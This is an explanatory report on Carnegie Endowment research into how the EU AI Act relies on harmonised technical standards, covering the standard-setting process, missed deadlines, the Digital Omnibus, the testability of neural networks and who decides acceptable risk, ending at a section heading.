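# Carnegie Endowment research on technical standards and the EU AI Act

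## How the EU AI Act relies on technical standards, and what Carnegie wrote about it

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans some practices outright, sets separate duties for general-purpose models such as GPT-4, and sets product rules for "high-risk" AI systems, meaning systems that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery as examples. A company that wants to sell a high-risk system in the EU must first ensure it meets a list of loosely worded legal requirements. For example, data must have "appropriate statistical properties", and people must be able to oversee the system "effectively".

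At the Commission's request and under its review, private standards bodies do most of the work of turning phrases like these into something an engineer can check. Between January 2023 and March 2024, a few authors at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, studied who does this work. Hadrien Pouget and Ranj Zuhdi (2024) used both phrases in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* to show how much the law leaves open. Carnegie takes no institutional positions, so the views are the authors' own.

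### The legal mechanism

The Act borrows its structure from EU product safety law, which also covers machinery and medical devices. Under that model, the legislator writes "essential requirements", which bind companies to a result but leave the method open. For high-risk AI, these requirements are in Articles 9 to 15 and cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They are deliberately vague. As Pouget (2023) explains in *The EU's AI Act Is Barreling Toward AI Standards That Do Not Exist*, EU product laws are only specific enough to create binding obligations, and harmonised standards then "fill in the blanks".

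A technical standard is an agreed document on how to make, describe or test something, and it can be very detailed. The US federal standard for children's booster seats runs to more than 18,000 words and fixes the temperature at which testers must wash the dummies' clothes. A harmonised standard is one that a European standards body writes because the Commission asked for it. Once the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, anyone who follows it gains a "presumption of conformity": authorities must assume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, since a public authority that doubts the product now has to disprove conformity. The presumption reaches no further than the standard does. An annex to each cited standard maps its clauses to the articles of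 the Act, and whatever the annex leaves out remains the provider's own problem. (A provider, in the Act's vocabulary, is roughly the developer.)

The standards are voluntary, and a provider may interpret the law for itself and comply in some other way. But it must then typically prove that its solution protects consumers at least as well as the harmonised standard would, which is why Pouget thought the standards would be so influential. *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023), Pouget's essay for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, points out that non-discrimination is a fundamental right in the EU. A company could therefore follow every standard, and be presumed to comply with the Act, but still be held responsible for a system that turned out to discriminate.

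Legislating this way lets experts revise a standard when the technology changes, without lawmakers having to amend the Act, and lets the state draw on industry knowledge that it lacks. But committees that most people have never heard of may end up deciding how much protection people get. In *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, Margot Kaminski and Andrew Selbst (2025) call the Act a "legal exoskeleton", meaning hard law around a soft core of technical standards, and they see a threat to both its substance and its legitimacy.

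### From request to citation

Three organisations write European standards: CEN for most subjects, CENELEC for electrical engineering and ETSI for telecommunications. They are private, though EU law governs them. CEN and CENELEC took on the standards for the AI Act, and in June 2021 they set up a joint technical committee for AI, JTC 21. National standards bodies, one per country, supply the experts and cast the votes.

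*Standard Setting*, an explainer on artificialintelligenceact.eu, divides standard setting into six stages. Pouget put together the first version, and Koen Holtman and Tekla Emborg rewrote it in 2025.

1. The Commission issues a standardisation request, which states what the standards must cover and by when. It first consults the standards bodies and other interested groups, and representatives of the member states have to approve the text. CEN and CENELEC may refuse a request. They usually accept, even when they doubt the date. The Commission adopted its first AI request in May 2023, while the Act was still a proposal, and replaced it two years later with the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which follows the final law. The list of ten topics runs from risk management and dataset quality to conformity assessment.

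2. JTC 21 drafts the standards. The experts in its working groups get no pay from CEN or CENELEC, must keep working drafts confidential, and need consensus before a text can move on. Commission officials attend the meetings as observers and flag problems early, but they do not write the text. Critics have long objected to the closed doors, and in November 2026 the European Ombudsman, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), took up the issue.

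3. In the enquiry, the national standards bodies vote and comment on a complete draft. Their comments often conflict, so the experts look for a compromise or simply reject some of them. They can also drop a passage that has proved too controversial, and the standard may then no longer cover everything the Commission asked for.

4. The national standards bodies hold a formal vote on the revised text. A "no" can send it back for more drafting. In October 2025, with the work well behind schedule, CEN and CENELEC made an exception, which they described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025): a draft that does well in the enquiry can skip the formal vote, and any comments wait for the next version of the standard. That saves months, presumably, but it also removes the second vote, which had given experts a reason to take a country's objections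 seriously.

5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, typically for sale. This has become awkward for documents with legal effect. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, and by mid-2025 it was still unclear what the ruling would do to a system that lives partly on sales.

6. The Commission assesses whether the published text satisfies both the request and the Act. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, and only then does the presumption of conformity begin. In January 2023 Pouget expected outside consultants from Ernst & Young to check the standards first, as happens for some other EU product laws. For the AI Act the Commission decided to do that job itself.

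EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to complete this process. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect, through the Official Journal, to 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links it mainly to Article 17, which requires providers to run a quality management system. The standard therefore concerns how a company organises its work. Other standards in the set have to cover the properties of the AI system itself, where Pouget expected problems.

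The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Most of the standards were not ready, and an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), postponed the rules.

### The international bodies and the national enforcers

When JTC 21 began its work, ISO and IEC, the international counterparts of CEN and CENELEC, had already been developing AI standards together since 2017. The Vienna Agreement commits CEN to coordinate its work with ISO, and the Frankfurt Agreement does the same for CENELEC and IEC. Under these agreements, the European bodies align their work with international standards as far as possible and can adopt an international standard whole. World Trade Organization rules also encourage this alignment, because a standard developed locally can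 act as a trade barrier.

For the AI Act, however, the 2025 request says that CEN and CENELEC may build on an international standard only if it is compatible with the Act's purpose, definitions and requirements. According to the Commission, ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, is not compatible because its goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the Act requires. The Commission therefore asked for a new standard, which resulted in EN 18286.

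Two kinds of institution then apply the requirements to products. Notified bodies are organisations officially authorised to assess products before they go on sale, and they do so where the Act requires a third-party check. Otherwise, the provider assesses its own product. Market surveillance authorities are the national regulators who police products on the market, and they have the final say, even over a product that a notified body wrongly approved. A good standard gives all of them the same criteria. Pouget warned that without one, each notified body and authority would have to work out case by case what "suitable" or "appropriate" means, which would be very expensive and produce inconsistent results.

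### One duty, from the Act to the engineer

Under Article 9, a company that sells CV-sorting software must manage the system's risks until the residual risk, meaning the risk left after all its precautions, "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Article 8 also requires the company to take the generally acknowledged state of the art into account. The software might still rank women slightly below men with the same record, even after the company has narrowed the gap as far as it can. The phrase "judged to be acceptable" sets no numerical limit for the remaining risk and does not specify to whom it must be acceptable.

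According to Holtman and Emborg, a standard could answer that last question and describe how to reach the judgement, for instance through a team that combines knowledge of recruitment, of what society expects from it and of the technology. It could also name techniques for estimating the remaining risk, specify when the company should consult the people affected, and provide checklists of hazards that any competent practitioner should know about.

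A standard for Article 9 probably could not add a threshold. Food safety experts can decide that lead in a given food is acceptable below a certain number of parts per million, and a laboratory can then test for it without having to judge what level is safe. Holtman and Emborg doubt that AI experts can write anything similar for Article 9, because the Act covers too many kinds of system and few of them have the decades of market experience on which food limits are based. They expect standards to prescribe a process that still requires expert judgement to carry out.

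The draft standard for this part of the Act, CEN's *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228), sets out a process for identifying hazards, estimating and evaluating the risks, controlling them, and monitoring whether the controls work. It applies to fundamental rights as well as health and safety. If the Commission cites a standard like this, the CV company can follow it and receive the presumption of conformity, and a regulator who objects has to show what is wrong. But the presumption would mostly cover the company's process for making decisions, and the company would still be the first to judge whether the remaining gap between men and women is small enough.

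### The Carnegie publications

Before joining Carnegie, Pouget was a research assistant in computer science at Oxford, where he published several papers on testing and evaluating machine-learning systems, according to the Carnegie Endowment's profile, *Hadrien Pouget*. That background probably explains why he first asks whether the necessary tests exist, when lawyers writing about the Act could easily assume they do. He has since left Carnegie.

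Pouget's first piece on the topic appeared in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, on 12 January 2023. In it he asked whether effective AI standards were technically feasible, and he had serious doubts. In his Ada Lovelace Institute essay, published on 5 April, he raised a different concern about which decisions belong in standards when industry leads the bodies that write them. His explainer for artificialintelligenceact.eu, also from 2023, was meant as an accessible guide to the process. Holtman, of the AI Standards Lab, and Emborg, of the Future of Life Institute, have since rewritten it, so its present text is poor evidence of what Pouget thought at the time.

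Pouget and Matt O'Shaughnessy published *Reconciling the U.S. Approach to AI* on 3 May 2023. They wanted to correct the impression that the United States had no AI policy because it had no AI Act, and they describe a mix of agency actions and narrow laws. The article also provides a useful contrast with the European mechanism. On instructions from Congress, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had written an AI Risk Management Framework, a collection of good practices for any organisation that uses AI. The framework is voluntary, and NIST encourages users to pick the parts that suit them.

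European harmonised standards are voluntary too, but in a much weaker sense, because a company that ignores one must still meet the legal requirement behind it and prove that it has. Ignoring NIST's framework breaks no rule and requires no explanation. NIST can therefore stay general and leave the details to its readers, but harmonised standards must offer an "objectively verifiable" way to comply, so Pouget thought the people writing them could not be as ambiguous. The American approach may become more binding over time. NIST's 2014 cybersecurity framework started out in a similar role, and executive orders and legislation later referred to it.

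Pouget's article with Zuhdi, a consultant on software quality and medical-device regulation, is dated 5 March 2024, after the EU's institutions had reached a deal on the Act. It is the most practical of the set. Pouget and Zuhdi compare AI standards with those for medical devices, machinery and cars to show what is missing, and they make recommendations on risk assessment, risk mitigation and general-purpose models. The EU has since turned to a code of practice for general-purpose models.

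Carnegie also published work on the geopolitics of European AI policy. In *Charting the Geopolitics and European Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published one day after Pouget and Zuhdi's paper, Raluca Csernatoni asks whether the EU can lead the world in regulating AI while it trails the United States and China in building it. She uses "standard" to mean a set of rules that other countries might copy, not a technical standard, and doubts that Europe can establish one alone.

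## Whether requirements for AI can be made testable

In January 2023, Pouget doubted that anyone understood AI well enough to write the standards that the Act relies on. His article for Lawfare concerns neural networks, the systems behind most recent progress in AI, which learn from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A harmonised standard has to be objectively verifiable, so that different assessors who check the same system reach the same answer.
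2. Nobody knows how to build an advanced neural network that reliably respects people's safety and rights, or how to test whether a given network does.
3. Tools for explaining a network's decisions, and human supervision that depends on them, do not make up for this.
4. Standards for neural networks in high-risk uses will therefore be too weak, or too vague or late to help, or so strict that they keep many networks off the market.

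### The case in 2023

Most of Pouget's evidence consists of failures that nobody expected. Some image classifiers had learned to recognise the background of a photo instead of the object in it. Others relied on pixel patterns that people cannot see, which researchers discovered only when someone thought to test for it. OpenAI had tried to stop ChatGPT from producing dangerous content, but users found ways around its precautions within hours. A test only catches a failure that somebody has imagined, so Pouget thought any set of tests for "robustness" or "accuracy" would probably have large gaps.

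Pouget was no more hopeful about explanations of AI decisions. LIME and SHAP, two well-known tools, estimate which parts of an input mattered most to a single decision, such as which line of a CV lowered the score. He cites a 2020 study showing that a developer can abuse both tools to make an untrustworthy model look reliable. He also quotes Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, who said "most of today's explainable A.I. is nonsense".

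Pouget thought that no test or fix, even an expensive one, existed for failures such as a Tesla on autopilot missing a stop sign or hiring software spreading bias through a whole recruitment process. He therefore did not attribute them to careless companies. If the world's leading engineers cannot find a test or fix, a standards committee probably won't either.

He conceded that the existing tools might be good enough for narrow, low-risk uses if each application had its own standard. He also conceded that standards could require monitoring, documentation and record-keeping, which would help regulators weed out bad systems, though they might also create false confidence.

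Pouget described three possible outcomes. In one, the standards bodies would rely on the flawed tests that already exist, some of which a company can game, and dangerous systems would reach the market with a presumption of conformity. He thought this might be the most likely result if the Commission left the work entirely to bodies in which industry has so much influence.

The standards might also be vague or late. Pouget's example of vagueness was NIST's framework, whose most specific guidance is roughly that an organisation should plan and document its responses to its most significant risks. If drafts that vague kept failing the Commission's checks, the Commission might write the rules itself. Otherwise, assessors and regulators would have to decide case by case.

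Alternatively, the EU could accept that some systems cannot meet the requirements and keep them off its market. Pouget had some sympathy for this view. He argued that if there is no "suitable" way to manage the risks of a complex network, the system should change rather than the law. Standards would then set a high bar, perhaps a different one for each context, and developers would have to show that their network met it. Some would have to use simpler and less powerful AI.

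### What a mature safety standard looks like

In their 2024 article, Pouget and Zuhdi made the problem more concrete by looking at industries that already have good standards. IEC 61508, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems, has four "safety integrity levels", based on how much risk a failure would pose. A table lists the actions developers should take at each level, with stricter demands at higher levels. The car and medical-device industries have adapted the idea in their own standards.

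EU rules can be even more exact. The Commission wrote common specifications, its substitute for a harmonised standard, for tests that diagnose conditions such as HIV or SARS-CoV-2. These leave laboratories little room to disagree because they fix how many experiments to run, whether laypeople or experts should administer the test, which metrics to record and what result counts as a pass.

Pouget and Zuhdi found nothing comparable for AI. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research body, had reviewed eight promising AI standards and rated all of them middling or poor for "maturity and level of detail". It also expected problems in assessing compliance with almost all of them. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights similarly complained that people often use the phrase "high quality data" without defining it.

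IEEE 7001, a transparency standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, defines five tiers of transparency towards users, auditors and the public. An assessor can check objectively which tier a system reaches. But the tiers are not linked to a risk assessment, so a company that sells CV-sorting software cannot learn from the standard which tier it needs. One of the standard's requirements is a function that gives users "a brief and immediate explanation of the system's most recent activity". An assessor can confirm that the function exists, but researchers still disagree about what makes such an explanation good.

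Some standards organisations went further and suggested that the EU should not use its product safety framework for AI at all if it wanted both subjective tests and a high level of legal certainty.

### Why a tester can take software apart but not a trained network

The programmers of a lift controller, for example, can write one function that reads the door sensor and another that determines whether the cabin may move. Each function has a specification, so a tester can check each one separately and then check whether they work together. If the cabin moves while the door is open, the programmers can reproduce the fault and trace it to particular lines of code. IEC 61508 relies on this kind of checking.

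Training a neural network adjusts a huge quantity of numbers until the outputs fit the examples. Nobody writes these numbers individually, and no single number has a specification that a tester could check it against. A CV-sorting network may have no component that deals with gender, and a preference for men could be spread across numbers that also help it read job titles and dates. Pouget and Zuhdi compare ordinary software to an engine and most machine-learning systems to the human body.

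That leaves tests of the whole system, which provide little evidence about situations that nobody tried. Pouget and Zuhdi point out that Waymo and Cruise had evaluated their driverless cars over more than a million miles, and that unacceptable accidents still happened. IEC 61508 recommends against AI in safety-critical systems because AI is hard to verify at a granular level. ISO and IEC had announced a document on AI in safety functions, but only as a technical specification, which they use as a precursor to a full standard when a lot remains uncertain.

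### How well the premises hold up

The demand for objective verification is weaker than Pouget's argument needs it to be. It requires only that assessors can agree on whether a company followed the standard, not that following the standard makes the system safe. A rule that a system must record every decision with a time stamp would easily meet this demand. So would a rule that the company must measure the average gap between men's and women's scores on a fixed set of CVs, since two assessors would get the same number. A standard for AI can therefore be fully verifiable and still leave out most of what people care about.

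Even after a system's accuracy and robustness have been measured, someone must decide whether the results satisfy the law. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of both, and measurements alone do not establish what level is appropriate.

The claim that nobody can test a neural network is too sweeping. Pouget and Zuhdi themselves report that 240 AI-based medical devices obtained the CE mark, which indicates conformity with EU rules, between 2015 and March 2020. More than half were for radiology, and no standard covered AI in this setting. Most of the devices did one narrow task and had learned it from a well-defined, closed dataset, so regulators felt they understood the inputs and outputs well enough to judge. This supports Pouget's concession about narrow uses and probably stretches it, because he had limited it to low-risk ones and a tool that reads medical scans can do serious harm.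 (The CE marks do not prove that the devices were safe, of course.)

His doubts are more convincing for systems that handle widely varying inputs, where a good test result is weaker evidence of how the system will perform on the next case. But much of his evidence came from image classifiers and an early chatbot, and he allowed for "leaps in knowledge within the next few years".

On transparency, Pouget is probably right about the explanation tools of the time, but human oversight involves more than explanations. Article 14 of the Act also requires that the people overseeing a system can override its output or stop it, which an assessor can verify without knowing how the network works internally. Still, a recruiter needs a reason to override a ranking, and one that is slightly unfair to women can look normal when the recruiter considers one applicant at a time.

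### Standards for the process

If performance is hard to measure, a standard can instead govern how the company works. It can specify who is responsible, which risks the company must consider, what it must test and record, and when it must act on the results. This is the strongest reply to Pouget, and much of what JTC 21 has produced so far takes this approach. Both the draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, and the finished standard on quality management, EN 18286, set out processes.

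ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, is pleased with EN 18286. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the standard turns legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified". EVS, the Estonian standards body, expects it to give companies a clearer way to show conformity, especially with Article 17. Both have a stake in the standard, since ANEC's experts worked on the text from the start and EVS publishes the Estonian edition. The standard also only gained legal effect in October 2026, so these expectations are little evidence of how companies get on with it in practice.

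Older industries regulate processes too. The table in IEC 61508 mostly lists things to do. But for ordinary software, those actions include checking the code itself, piece by piece, which gives people good reason to expect a safer product. A company that trains a neural network can follow every step of a careful process and still miss a failure that nobody thought to test for.

Whether a process is enough depends on which article of the Act it has to satisfy. Article 17 requires a quality management system, so a standard that describes one can fully meet that requirement. Article 9 requires a process for managing risk, but also requires the remaining risk to be acceptable. Article 15 mostly requires a result. A process standard could require the CV company to choose its accuracy measures and limits before testing, record the results, and hold back any version that misses the limits. Two assessors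 could agree that the company had done all of this and still disagree about whether the limits were adequate.

So the reply only partly succeeds for Articles 9 and 15. It gives regulators something definite to check, which is more than Pouget allows in his most pessimistic passages. But he had already accepted that standards could cover documentation and monitoring, and he objected that these do not show whether a system is safe. EN 18286 touches on risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity, but it mainly addresses Article 17, where his objection hardly applies.

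### What Pouget and Zuhdi recommended

Pouget and Zuhdi still wanted more technical detail, and asked the standards bodies to state exactly which AI technologies, learning methods and uses each standard covers, because an accuracy test for a translation service may be useless for image recognition in a driverless car. They also wanted standards for individual sectors that use only the relevant parts of the general ones. For example, an explanation is valuable when software ranks job applicants, but a doctor in an emergency may have no time to read one and needs other safeguards.

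The third recommendation was to invest in AI experts for the market surveillance authorities and notified bodies. If precise standards are hard to write, these bodies need people who can assess a system without them.

Narrower standards would probably be easier to test against, but the committees would have to write many more of them, and they were struggling to finish the general ones. Hiring experts makes sense however the standards turn out, but it also amounts to admitting that results will depend on the assessor's skill, which objective verification was supposed to prevent.

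The Digital Omnibus partly addresses all three. The European Parliament and Council want the Commission to request further standards that combine the AI Act's requirements with those of laws on particular products. These should build on the AI Act standards already cited in the Official Journal. By October 2026, there was only one. The Omnibus also provides for a list of codes that specify which types of AI system and underlying technology each notified body is competent to assess.

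### The missed deadlines and the Digital Omnibus

CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline for delivering the standards and then the August 2025 deadline in the Commission's revised request, as Tristan Marcelin (2026) of the European Parliament's research service recounts in *AI Act – Implementation timeline*. In October 2026, every standard except EN 18286 was still in development.

By then lawmakers had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

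The European Parliament approved the Omnibus in a final vote on 16 June 2026, with 423 in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions, according to its press release. The Council approved it on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, so Marcelin's date of 29 May for adoption by both institutions cannot be right. The law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

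This looks most like the one of Pouget's three outcomes in which the standards are unfinished. He was right that the standards would be late and that this would cause real trouble. But he expected that assessors and regulators would have to manage without them if the Act applied before they were ready, and he did not consider that lawmakers might move the date.

Technical difficulty also cannot explain the whole delay. Pouget thought standards could handle record-keeping, yet the logging standard was late as well. The Slovenian edition of the draft is dated 1 July 2026 in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026), six months after the equivalent draft of EN 18286 in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). If the limits of AI science had been the main obstacle, the logging standard should have been one of the first to be finished.

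More ordinary causes probably mattered a lot. The experts are volunteers who must reach consensus, and the Commission sent its first request more than a year before the Act's text was final. The Omnibus cites late standards, but also late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. In October 2026 the Commission proposed to speed up European standard-setting in general, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), so it apparently does not think slowness is a problem only for AI standards.

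The remaining standards could still turn out weak or strict. This will be easier to judge once assessors have used the final texts on real products. If assessors often reach different verdicts on the same system, the standards are too vague. Products that follow every clause and still discriminate would suggest that the standards are weak, while companies giving up neural networks because they cannot meet the requirements would suggest that they are strict. Little of this evidence can appear before the rules start to apply in December 2027.

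### Too much deregulation, or too little

In *The EU's AI Power Play*, Csernatoni (2025) criticised the EU's turn towards deregulation about six months before the Commission proposed the Omnibus. Her main example is the proposed AI liability directive, which the Commission withdrew in 2025. It would have eased victims' burden of proving exactly how an AI system had harmed them.

Csernatoni thinks the EU is giving up safeguards without fixing what actually holds back its AI industry, chiefly a lack of investment, fragmented markets and dependence on foreign infrastructure. In 2023 the EU attracted $8 billion in AI venture capital, compared with $68 billion in the United States. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold nearly 70 percent of the European cloud market. She feared the EU would dismantle its rules before they "had a chance to deliver meaningful success".

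Her criticism only partly applies to the Omnibus. The high-risk rules lacked the standards that companies were supposed to follow, and experience with the EU's data protection law suggests that applying the rules anyway would have hurt small firms in particular. Pouget and Zuhdi had warned that unclear duties under that law disproportionately harmed small and medium-sized companies.

But the delay leaves people less protected in the meantime. If biased software rejects an applicant in early 2027, the applicant cannot rely on the Act's high-risk duties or the directive's easier burden of proof, and must rely on older law, such as the ban on discrimination. The gap may also outlast the delay, because a high-risk system lawfully on the market before the new date can generally stay on sale without meeting the requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly.

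The opposite criticism is that the delay did too little. Csernatoni summarises a 2024 report in which Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, blamed the EU's weak competitiveness largely on inconsistent and restrictive regulation. The report predates the Omnibus, but anyone who accepts its diagnosis has reason to find postponement inadequate. Companies will face much the same duties in December 2027, and if Pouget was right about neural networks, sixteen more months may not be enough to make those duties testable.

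If some systems cannot meet the requirements, lawmakers can loosen the requirements or keep those systems off the market. Pouget's argument does not settle which they should do, though Pouget preferred keeping the systems out. The Omnibus loosened the rules somewhat. It removed machinery from most of the Act, though the Commission must write similar requirements into the separate law on machinery by August 2028. It also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", so that AI which only assists users or optimises a product's performance no longer counts as one. The requirements in Articles 9 to 15 stay essentially the same for CV-sorting software.

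## Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Before selling CV-sorting software, a company must judge that the risk left after its precautions is acceptable. Manufacturers of machinery and medical devices have made such judgements for decades, and their standards include a method for making them. Pouget and Zuhdi describe this method in their 2024 article and show where it fails for AI.

### The risk matrix

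The manufacturer lists the hazards that could arise from using or misusing the product, and rates the severity and likelihood of each hazardous situation. In Pouget and Zuhdi's example, a "significant" harm is a serious injury, a permanent impairment or death. A "moderate" harm needs medical treatment, and a "negligible" one is temporary discomfort at most. Likelihood runs from "unlikely" (rare or remote) through "possible" (a few times in the product's lifetime) to "very likely". Some manufacturers use numerical probabilities instead.

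The two levels together identify a cell in a grid, usually three by three or five by five. The company also needs a risk acceptability policy, which states what to do about each cell. The grid below uses Pouget and Zuhdi's levels with an invented policy.

| | Unlikely | Possible | Very likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Significant** | Reduce | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| **Moderate** | Acceptable | Reduce | Unacceptable |
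| **Negligible** | Acceptable | Acceptable | Reduce |

Suppose a surgical instrument has a sharp corner that could seriously injure patients a few times over the instrument's lifetime. The harm is significant and possible, so the manufacturer has to act. It first tries to remove the hazard by rounding the corner. If that fails, it adds a guard, and it relies on warnings in the manual only as a last resort. For any risk that remains, it must show that its precautions match the state of the art and that the benefits outweigh the risk. It also monitors the product after sale and revises the assessment if injuries are more common than it estimated.

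The method works because people largely agree on how severe different harms are and how often they occur. Almost everyone considers a death worse than a bruise, and clinical literature and long experience give some idea of how often each happens. Someone still has to decide which combinations of severity and frequency are tolerable, but people can debate that decision using a shared scale.

### Why the matrix stalls on fundamental rights

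The AI Act also asks companies to manage risks to fundamental rights, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights contains fifty of them. A company has to work out which rights its product affects, how serious each infringement would be and what benefit could justify it. The maker of a hiring tool, for example, would have to decide whether ranking thousands of women slightly too low is worse than rejecting one applicant outright because of a disability, and whether a leak of applicants' home addresses is as serious as either. Pouget and Zuhdi note that courts usually settle such questions and that their answers vary across the EU.

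Existing standards are little help in deciding how much risk is acceptable. ISO 31000 on risk management, its AI counterpart ISO/IEC 23894 and NIST's framework all require an organisation to document consequences and set criteria for acceptable risk, but give no meaningful guidance on how. Even the rules that encourage medical-device makers to test on diverse groups of patients exist mainly because differences between groups can affect physical health.

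The standard setters at CEN and CENELEC were reluctant to set thresholds for rights because they felt they had neither the expertise nor the authority to interpret the law. Some of their critics, the consumer group ANEC and the network of campaign groups European Digital Rights, agreed that a technical committee should not decide, and wanted these decisions to stay within "the democratic process". But Galvagna (2023) pointed out in *Inclusive AI governance* that without a standard, the decision generally falls to each company.

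### A hiring tool that passes one test and fails another

As an example of a threshold, Pouget and Zuhdi suggest that software that evaluates job applicants could require further investigation if its scores consistently differ by 20 percent between protected groups, such as men and women. The threshold might be much lower for access to medical services.

In an invented example, a CV-sorting tool gives men a mean score of 70 and women a mean score of 58. The gap is 12 points, or 17 percent of the men's score, so it does not trigger an investigation. The employer then interviews everyone who scores above 63, which is 60 percent of the men and 42 percent of the women. The women's pass rate is 0.70 times the men's, so the tool passes the test on mean scores but fails the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign of employment discrimination.

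The result also depends on details that look purely technical. Twelve points is 17 percent of 70 but 21 percent of 58, so the tool fails the 20 percent test if the company divides by the women's score instead. The four-fifths result depends on the cut-off. Assume that scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 26, which fits the figures above:

| Cut-off | Men who pass | Women who pass | Ratio | Four-fifths rule |
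|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 88% | 76% | 0.86 | Passes |
| 63 | 60% | 42% | 0.70 | Fails |
| 80 | 35% | 20% | 0.57 | Fails |

The employer may choose the cut-off long after the provider has assessed and sold the software, so the provider may not know which row applies.

No calculation can settle which measure is right, because choosing one means deciding which kind of unfairness matters most. Mean scores include people who were never close to an interview, while pass rates show who got one, which is presumably what a rejected applicant cares about. Neither measure shows whether the tool misjudged anyone. To check that, the company might compare only the applicants who would have done the job well, if it could identify them.

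In his 2023 essay for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Pouget cites the four-fifths rule as evidence that it may be possible to standardise ethical questions like this. He also considers a more modest option, a standard that lists possible metrics for bias without setting a threshold, but adds that "maybe even that is too much". If such a standard listed both measures, the company with the invented tool could report whichever one the tool passes.

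### The objection to industry-led committees

The Ada Lovelace Institute essay is mostly about whether standards bodies should make such choices at all. Industry-led standard setting works well for choices like Blu-ray versus HD DVD, where companies had the knowledge and governments had little reason to get involved. It also works for children's booster seats, because the safety tests are well understood. With AI, a technical decision is often also a value judgement. For example, the Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC referred to the "representativeness" of datasets, and Pouget asks whether that is a mathematical, legal or moral question.

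People outside industry also find it hard to take part. Standards bodies charge membership fees and do not usually publish their current drafts. A finished standard can cost hundreds of pounds and refer to others that the reader must also buy. Most people with the right technical skills work in industry. Newcomers struggle to tell which decisions matter or when to get involved.

Galvagna found much the same in interviews for the Ada Lovelace Institute. Most experts said civil society faced prohibitive barriers to meaningful participation, including the time it takes, the complexity and opacity of the process, and the dominance of industry. The sample was small, partly because the names of JTC 21's experts are generally not public, which is consistent with the complaint about opacity.

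But Galvagna did not think more participation would solve the problem, because it was unlikely to provide the political and legal guidance the Act lacks. EU law on boats sets maximum noise levels in decibels, so the standards body only has to work out how to meet them. The AI Act sets no comparable limits, so the political part of the question remains unanswered.

JTC 21 may be less dominated by industry than it was in 2023. According to a 2025 questionnaire that the European Commission cited in February 2026, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group for the risk management standard. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that consumer groups, trade unions and several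 non-profits attended the committee's November 2025 plenary in Copenhagen, which had around 200 registered participants.

The figure of "more than half" is hard to interpret because it combines very different groups, and an "independent" could be a consultant with industry clients. The results are on a platform that requires a login, and its membership list does not show who employs each expert. The European Commission has no official statistics of its own. A headcount is also a poor measure of influence. A large company can pay its staff to follow a standard for years, while ETUC receives on average €366,000 a year from the EU for its work on standards in every field.

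The Commission thinks industry should have a central role, because the work needs technical expertise and companies are the main users of the standards. These are good reasons to have companies help design test methods, but much weaker reasons to let them decide how much discrimination is tolerable.

### What stands behind a standard

Pouget accepts that standards can involve value judgements. Medical standards involve complex ones, and he argues in the Ada Lovelace Institute essay that this works because standards are only one part of the system. In a malpractice trial, expert witnesses can help the court decide what a reasonable doctor would have done, and following a standard does not necessarily excuse a doctor who caused harm. Regulators also assess new drugs before patients get them.

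AI has only some of this backing. A court can hold a company responsible for discrimination, but no agency has to approve CV-sorting software before it goes on sale, because the provider does the assessment itself. Patients often know that something has gone wrong, whereas a rejected applicant may never find out how the software scored anyone. A badly chosen threshold could therefore do harm for a long time before a case about it reached court.

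Pouget also doubted that standards would bring countries closer together on AI. Governments disagree even about physical safety, and he expected "fairness" to be harder to agree on. He pointed to tension over China's conduct in international standards bodies and to the EU's 2022 strategy for reducing foreign influence in its own standards bodies. Agreed standards can also suit some countries better than others. Richer countries led the work on international food safety standards, and poorer countries that hoped to export food found the extra cost harder to bear.

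His doubts look justified so far, at least on risk. The European Commission rejected the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 partly because of a "foundational" difference over what risk means. ISO usually defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can include a company's own commercial objectives, whereas the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm.

### Whether the Commission would do better

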